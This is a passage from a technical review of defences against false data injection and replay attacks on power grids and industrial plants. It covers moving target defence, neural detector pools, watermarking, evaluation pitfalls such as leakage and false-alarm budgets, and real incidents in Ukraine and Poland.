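| Optimising against the worst attacks | 93.8% | $8,900 | 92.4% | $29,700 |
| Generative model trained on good plans | 98.5% | $1,700 | 97.3% | $5,400 |

Even at $1,700 an hour, running the defence continuously would cost about $15 million a year. The attacks were also large, moving the grid's voltages and angles by at least a tenth of their normal range.

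The defence looks much weaker in *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits* (Wu, Liu and Liu, 2026). The study also used a 118-bus system, but with 16 available devices, reactance changes of up to about 13%, and attacks confined to one region. It allowed at most four on/off changes over three periods. With three devices active at a time, the least detectable attack raised an alarm only about 13% of the time, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. At another set of operating points, the modelled detection rate for such an attack was 11% even with all 16 devices active.

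Part of the gap between 98.5% and 13% arises because one study reports an average and the other reports the worst case. The smaller attacks and weaker changes explain much of the rest. On this system, the noise-weighted sum of squared residuals normally averages 835 and varies by about 41, which easily hides a small inconsistency. Wu and colleagues caution that their attacks barely changed the voltage at the targeted bus they checked, so the low detection rate may not apply to attacks that hide a dangerous voltage drop.

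### What the attacker can notice

An attacker who reads the grid's traffic can also run the residual test. After the 20% change in the triangle, with the same power entering each bus, the genuine readings become 0.94, 0.66 and 0.46, but under the old model the third should be 0.28. The attacker sees a residual of 0.108, ten times the residual the operator sees from the injection of 0.1. This reveals that the grid has changed, and the attacker can wait and learn the new model.

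Operators can hide the change by choosing reactances that keep the flows the same. Raising the reactance of the first line by 8% and the third by 20% keeps the readings at 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. But these readings fit both the old and new models, so an attacker can scale them all up by 10% and they will still fit both. To the operator, this looks like a rise in demand. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that hidden changes in published designs also can't expose every attack, and that a hidden change may become noticeable as power flows shift.

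Xiao and Weng tested an attacker who learns from readings taken after the grid is changed. The detection rate fell as the attacker collected more readings. It fell fastest when the operator balanced detection against cost, because that method chose similar changes whenever the grid was in a similar condition. Picking at random from five generated plans kept the detection rate substantially higher.

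Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite an estimate that changing reactances every few hours is frequent enough. That may leave little margin, because Xiao and Weng's earlier attacker, who learned the measurement manifold from recordings, needed 1,440 sets of readings for the best results, which takes 96 minutes at one set every four seconds. Real readings taken that close together vary less than the simulated ones did, so learning should take longer.

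An operator can reduce operating costs by changing reactances only after another detector raises an alarm. The change also reduces false alarms, because readings fit the new model when there is no attack but may not when there is one. This approach does not help against a statistically typical attack that the detector misses, because the operator never makes the change.

### A changing pool of neural networks

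A moving-target defense can also change the detector. Chen and colleagues studied adversarial injections, which the attacker keeps consistent while adjusting them until a neural network labels them normal.

Their defence replaces the single network with a pool that votes:

1. The operator trains a base network on 5,000 normal sets of readings and 5,000 consistent injections.
2. Software makes ten copies, changes each copy's weights at random by up to 10%, and retrains each on injections of a different typical size.
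3. Some of the copies also go through adversarial training.
4. The majority decides, and the operator replaces the pool at regular intervals.

An injection that evades one neural network often fails against others because their decision boundaries differ. Chen and colleagues also combined the pool with reactance changes. The table gives their main results for the 14-bus system under the DC model.

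| Defence | Detection rate | Increase in generation cost | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six adversarially trained | 94.2% | None | 64 minutes |
| Large reactance changes, residual test only | Over 99% | 1.6% | None |
| Fairly large changes, pool without adversarial training | Over 99% | 0.96% | 18 minutes |
| Small changes, pool with one adversarially trained | Over 99% | 0.1% | 26 minutes |

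The 94.2% figure, which Chen and colleagues call accuracy, is the detection rate for adversarial injections. Combining the two defences clearly improved detection, since small reactance changes with the residual test alone caught only 9% of these attacks.

The attacker in these tests knew the old grid model and every parameter of the base network, but did not know the pool. Chen and colleagues built all the test attacks against the base network and then ran them on the pool, so they measured how well attacks on an old network work against its successors. An attacker who knew the method could train a similar pool and look for injections that fool most of its members, but nobody has tested that attack here. In experiments by Hoque and colleagues, an attacker who queried the real detector did considerably more damage than one who used a substitute.

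Four fixed defences, including defensive distillation and adversarial training, detected none of the adversarial injections. Their comparison with the pool is uneven, though, because the attacker could directly probe the networks with these defences but not the pool.

Chen and colleagues measure reactance change by what they call the smallest principal angle between the sets of readings that the old and new models allow, and they report values up to 0.4. On the 14-bus system, these sets share at least six dimensions, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The reported values must be for a larger angle, and they don't guarantee detection of the worst attack.

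### A secret signal in the commands

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back later, when the grid is in a different state. The recording already has the right noise and relations between meters, so the attacker needs no model or training. *DynaMark* (2025), a study of machine tools, shows that if the recording was made under operating conditions similar to the current ones, the controller's residuals are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones.

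Physical watermarking adds a small secret random signal to the control inputs. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) sets out how it works for a linear system. The state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B(uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ

where u is the normal command, e is the watermark and w is random disturbance. The matrices A and B describe how the system responds to its own state and to commands. The controller receives readings z and calculates the part of each new reading that it can't explain:

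rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − Azₜ − B(uₜ + eₜ)

With genuine readings, r is just the disturbance and is uncorrelated with the watermark e. Replayed readings contain the response to an old watermark instead of the current one. The controller still subtracts the response to the current watermark, so r becomes correlated with e, with covariance −BΣ, where Σ is the covariance of the watermark.

A stronger watermark exposes a replay sooner but disturbs the system more. In a system with one input and one output, a watermark whose effect has half the standard deviation of the natural disturbance adds 25% to the variance of the disturbance. A correlation test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then catch 95% of replays after about 60 steps, or four minutes at one step every four seconds. If the effect has only a fifth of the disturbance's standard deviation, it adds 4% to the variance, but the test needs about 290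 steps, or 19 minutes. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends this trade-off to nonlinear systems and designs the watermark together with the controller.

These methods generally assume an explicit model of the system and few measurements, as *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) notes. A large grid has many measurements, most of which barely respond to any one power station. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a more local version for distribution grids, in which the inverters of solar panels and batteries add small voltage variations and the operator checks each sensor for the pattern.

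The attacker must also be unable to read the commands, because someone who intercepts them on an unencrypted network can calculate the expected response and add it to the recording. The watermark works against replayed or invented readings, but it does not expose an attacker who adds a false offset to live readings, which still contain the genuine response, so most consistent injections go undetected.

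### Does this only move the secret?

Each of these defences replaces one secret with another. Instead of a grid model, the attacker now needs a key, the current reactances or the watermark. The secrets differ, though, in how long they must stay hidden.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shuffles the labels on phasor measurements every three seconds, so false values meant for one sensor land on another and leave a residual. The control centre restores some labels from a shared secret seed and the others by predicting what each sensor should read. The detection rate stayed above 92% against an attacker who could see how many sensors were shuffled and how they were divided between the two methods. The detection rate fell to 8.45% when the labels relied on the seed alone and the seed leaked.

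| Defence | What the attacker must not have | How long it must hold | How the operator renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure meters | The devices' keys, or control of the devices | Often years | New keys, or new hardware after a break-in |
| Reactance changes | The current reactances | Hours | New settings, at some operating cost |
| Pool of networks | The current networks | Hours | Retraining in under an hour or so |
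| Shuffled labels | The current seed | Three seconds | A new seed over a protected channel |
| Watermark | The random signal | Until the forged response is due | New random numbers at every step |

Changing a secret often limits the damage if it leaks. An attacker who learns yesterday's reactances or an old watermark gains little, whereas a stolen meter key works until someone replaces it. But reactances are weak secrets, because an attacker can gradually infer them from the grid's own readings. Random seeds and watermarks don't have this weakness if the operator generates fresh values each time.

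Renewing the secrets also depends on other secrets that last longer. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* assumes encrypted links to the D-FACTS devices, and Haider and colleagues assume a secure channel for the seed. An attacker who can read those links learns each new secret as soon as the operator sends it. Haider and colleagues' channel connects the same two points as the shuffled readings, so where it has enough capacity, it would be simpler to authenticate the readings directly.

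Moving target defence can still reduce the number of links that need protection. Xiao and Weng's 118-bus system has 37 D-FACTS devices, whereas an operator relying on ordinary power meters would have to secure at least 117 of them to rule out every consistent injection. Moving target defence gives a weaker guarantee, though, because many outdated injections go undetected. None of these secrets protects against an intruder inside the control centre, who can read the keys, the planned reactances and the watermark there.

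## How far the evidence applies to operating grids

Researchers usually measure detection rates on simulated grids or short laboratory recordings, with false-alarm rates near 5% and attacks fixed in advance. An operating grid changes with the seasons, its operators can tolerate only a few false alarms a day, and an attacker may adapt to the detector. These differences all tend to make detectors perform better in published tests than they would in operation.

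### Shuffled and time-ordered tests

Hoque and colleagues tested one random forest on the same testbed recordings in four ways, changing only how they chose the test data. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

The highest score came from a test that divided 1,529 half-second windows at random into five groups, training the classifier on four groups and testing it on the fifth, in turn. Windows half a second apart are nearly identical, and a test window has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. This problem, called leakage, means the classifier can score well by matching a test window to a near-copy, which it could not do with new data.

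When Hoque and colleagues kept neighbouring windows together in blocks, the score fell to 0.93, but the training data could still come from after the test. They also ran tests that always trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones. Across eight cut-off points, the score averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. A final test on the last quarter of each recording gave 0.80.

Leakage therefore explains only about 0.03 of the fall. Hoque and colleagues attribute the rest to drift, or change in the data over time. Scores tended to be lower at later cut-offs, even though the classifier then had more training data, which supports this explanation. The windows of normal operation add up to only about three minutes, so the data drifted within minutes. Some of the drift may come from attacks moving from one stage to the next rather than from changes in the grid. A detector in service has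 to work for months, through changes in load, weather and equipment that such a short recording does not contain.

The same thing happened with other kinds of model.

| Model | Shuffled | Trained only on earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network, one window | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Neural network, five consecutive windows | 0.99 | 0.87 |
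| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The neural network that takes five windows at a time as input scored best on shuffled data, but its score fell the most in the time-ordered test. Shuffling raised scores by 0.05 to 0.12, and the four best models differed by 0.03 in the time-ordered test, so a comparison on shuffled data can easily pick the wrong model.

Because each type of attack was recorded in its own session, the classifier may partly be recognising sessions rather than attacks. Testing in time order does not solve this, because every split still trains and tests on the same sessions. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat even the lower scores as upper bounds. A simple check would be to record normal operation twice and train the same classifier to tell the two sessions apart. If it could, its attack-detection scores would probably partly reflect differences between sessions.

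Researchers still test on randomly chosen data. In *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids*, Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 years of hourly data for the Swiss, Spanish and German grids and picked 20% of the hours at random for testing. Some of their models also used data from the previous 24 hours, so the inputs for a test hour can overlap almost entirely with those for a training hour. Leakage between training and test data is probably less serious here, because they altered single hours scattered through the data, and neighbouring hours don't indicate whether a given hour was altered. But testing on random hours can't show how well a detector trained on one decade would work in the next.

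### Detection within an alarm budget

At one decision every four seconds, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 1,080 false alarms a day. To keep to three a day, the rate has to be about 0.014%, or one in 7,200.

Meeting this budget requires a higher threshold, which lowers the detection rate. The table extends the earlier example, in which an attack raises a reading's mean by half a standard deviation. The detector averages a batch of independent readings before each decision.

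| Readings per decision | False alarms a day at 5% | Detection rate at 5% | False-alarm rate for three a day | Detection rate at three a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 13% | 0.014% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 270 | 26% | 0.056% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 68 | 64% | 0.22% | 20% |
| 64 | 17 | 99% | 0.89% | 95% |

A detector that judges single readings would flag fewer than one in 1,000 attacked readings. An attack lasting an hour would be tested 900 times and have a 54% chance of causing at least one alarm. Averaging 64 readings works much better, but each decision takes more than four minutes. A tight limit on alarms therefore gives an attacker more time to act.

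Allowing fewer false alarms also lets an attacker make larger changes with the same chance of going undetected. In the three-bus triangle, the residual test misses a change of 0.034 to one reading half the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. With a budget of three false alarms a day, it misses a change of 0.066 half the time.

A false-alarm rate as low as one in 7,200 normal sets of readings is also hard to measure. Liu, Wu and Liu set the limits of their two-sided test from 1,200 normal sets, which is too few to find the threshold for that rate. A simulation can produce as many sets as needed, but it may not reproduce the rarest readings on a real grid, which come from storms, faults and failing meters.

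Passing uncertain cases to an analyst does not avoid the problem. On the testbed recordings, Hoque and colleagues raised macro-F1 from 0.956 to 0.993 by leaving the least certain 20% of windows unclassified for an analyst to review. With half-second windows, the analyst would have to review 1,440 windows an hour. The improved score also comes from a test that did not follow time order.

### A simulated process and a real plant

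*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on two industrial processes. One was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with 53 data channels. The other was a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 channels. The false-alarm rate was 0.1%. With one sample every 30 seconds, that is about three false alarms a day for a detector that judges every sample.

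Blakely altered recordings of normal operation in nine ways, each at four levels of severity. Blakely scaled each alteration to the channel's normal range so that the same design could run on both processes. Two of the nine alterations needed equipment that the simulated plant lacks.

The table gives results for the other seven at the second level of severity, where values are often far from normal but stay within the permitted range. The classical detectors include principal component analysis and isolation forests, and the neural ones are an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings. Each figure is the share of altered samples flagged by the best detector of its kind.

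| Alteration | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
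| Replayed old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drifting sensor with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the real plant in five of the seven cases. The best classical detector did equally well on both processes, except when the flow oscillated. This comparison favours the classical group somewhat, because it has four detectors to choose from and the neural group has two.

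Replay is the alteration closest to an attack made to look statistically normal, because it replaces current readings with genuine old ones. No detector in the table caught it on either process. The classical detectors caught every case in which related channels moved together, but those changes were large compared with normal variation. These results are therefore little evidence of whether the detectors would catch an attacker who keeps a false state close to ordinary operation.

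One classical detector looks for sudden changes, so it did no better than chance on the real plant when a constant offset moved the related channels. It also rated a sensor stuck at a false value as less suspicious than a working one, because the stuck sensor's readings had no noise. Forged meter readings without noise could mislead such a detector in the same way.

The ranking of the detectors carried over between the two plants better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 22% of detector pairs swapped order, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. This evidence is weak, because the agreement is statistically significant in Blakely's main analysis but not under two other ways of combining the results. Rankings also agreed better between the two plants than between different alterations on the same plant. If that holds more widely, a detector's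 score against one kind of attack is a poor guide to how it will rank against another.

The experiment can't show that simulation caused the difference, because the two plants also run different processes. The real plant was in steady operation in 96% of the labelled segments, with no start-ups or shutdowns, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do relatively better on a plant that changes state often. The test period was part of the training period, so the results don't measure how well the detectors cope with drift. None of the alterations was adapted to a detector.

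### How far an undetected attacker can go

Accuracy and detection rate measure performance against a fixed set of attacks. If an adaptive attacker always stays just below the threshold, the detection rate is zero for every detector, regardless of how much harm each one allows.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, propose a measure that still works in this case. It has two parts, which they calculate for each alarm threshold:

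- The expected time between false alarms is the length of an attack-free recording divided by the number of false alarms in it.
- The largest undetected deviation is how far an attacker who knows the detector can push a chosen quantity per unit of time without raising an alarm.

If two detectors have the same time between false alarms, the better one allows the smaller deviation. Time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate. A 0.1% rate means about three false alarms a day if the detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, but about 22 if it makes one every four seconds.

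This measure shows why it helps a detector to keep a history of its prediction errors. Suppose a detector predicts each reading, and its normal errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. With one reading every four seconds, a test that judges each error separately needs a threshold of 3.81 to limit false alarms to three a day, so an attacker can introduce an error of up to 3.81 at every step. With a cumulative-sum test that has an allowance of 1, the attacker can sustain an error of only 1 per step once the running total reaches the threshold. Raising the cumulative threshold reduces false alarms and lets the attacker add some extra error once, but it doesn't increase the error they can sustain. If each prediction builds on earlier forged readings, the errors add up over time.

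Urbina and colleagues tested attack detection on a room-sized water treatment plant. A simple linear model with a cumulative test caught all the attacks they first tried on the water's acidity, so a standard evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%. They then let the attacker adapt. Against a linear model, the attacker could now push the pH below 5, where the acid damages equipment, in less than three minutes without an alarm. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes but could not prevent it.

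In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a false water level. The test that judged each reading separately could prevent a spill only by raising many false alarms, while the cumulative test prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That average is uncertain because the attack-free recording lasted eight hours, long enough for only about three false alarms. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about one hour to 13 hours.

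On a grid, the deviation measured could be the error that an undetected attacker causes in the estimated flow on a line near its limit. The residual test would put no limit on this error if the attacker had an exact grid model, however many false alarms the operator accepted. The measure would also help in judging tests of slow attacks. At one step every four seconds, the slowest drift that Hoque and colleagues tested comes to 18 degrees an hour, and their 40-step runs on the 118-bus system would last less than three minutes, whereas a real attacker could go much more slowly.

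Urbina and colleagues point out that no single source of data suits both parts of the measure. Recordings from a working system give the most reliable count of false alarms, but researchers can't attack that system to measure the deviation an attack causes. Simulations allow any attack but give less realistic false alarms. A grid operator could combine the two by running a detector on its own past readings and simulating the attacks on its grid model. The result would be pessimistic, because the measure assumes that the attacker knows the detector's model, test and thresholds.

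### What attackers have done to real grids

Publicly documented attacks on grids look quite different from the attacks in these experiments. Presekal and colleagues briefly describe three in Ukraine. The first, in December 2015, caused an outage of several hours. The second, in 2016, had a smaller effect. The intruders entered through the office network and eventually sent malicious commands to substation devices. The third caused an outage in October 2022, which Presekal and colleagues attribute to Sandworm malware in the grid's control systems. Their summary doesn't establish whether the attackers also forged measurements.

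According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a national incident response team, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The same attackers hit a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska calls all the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the remote terminal units that report to the distribution operators. The operators lost communication and remote control, but the farms kept generating and the grid stayed stable. CERT Polska's account of these sites describes no forged readings. This kind of attack does not look statistically normal, because operators can see at once that data are missing.

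At the heat and power plant, the attackers tried to destroy data on the company's computers, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. Earlier signs of intrusion included unauthorized access between March and July. At some of the wind and solar farms, the attackers scanned the network four days before the attack. Detectors that monitor computers and network traffic could have picked up much of this activity without checking any measurements. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the December campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant, through a private mobile data network.

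The public record is too small to show that attackers don't forge measurements. Even if none of the four campaigns (three in Ukraine and one in Poland) had involved forged readings, and the four were a random sample of all attacks on grids, forgery could still feature in as many as 53% of attacks (at 95% confidence). The sample isn't random, because blackouts and broken equipment lead to investigations, whereas operators might never notice a successful forgery or might blame its effects on a faulty device.

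The Polish case suggests why an attacker might not bother to forge normal readings. Many of the damaged devices still had their default passwords, and the remote-access gateways at the farms did not require a second factor to log in. An attacker who only wants to break equipment or cut communications gains little from forgery. It would be more useful for misleading operators over a long period or delaying their response to other damage.

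The case also shows that attackers can reach the devices they would need to forge readings, since they had enough access to replace the software on some of the remote terminal units. Even if they controlled the units at 30 farms, they could not inject consistent false readings if the operators' own meters on the connecting lines disagreed. CERT Polska reports that the intruders at the heat and power plant stole sensitive information about its operations and explored its industrial control systems, but does not say that they took measurement records that a forger could learn from.

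Forgery can also look harder in laboratory tests with real equipment than in simulations. Earlier studies demonstrated attacks on substations that used a single forged message. When Presekal and colleagues tried this on a real industrial device, one message was not enough, because genuine messages kept arriving. An attacker would have to send more forged messages, which would give a detector based on message timing more anomalies to find.
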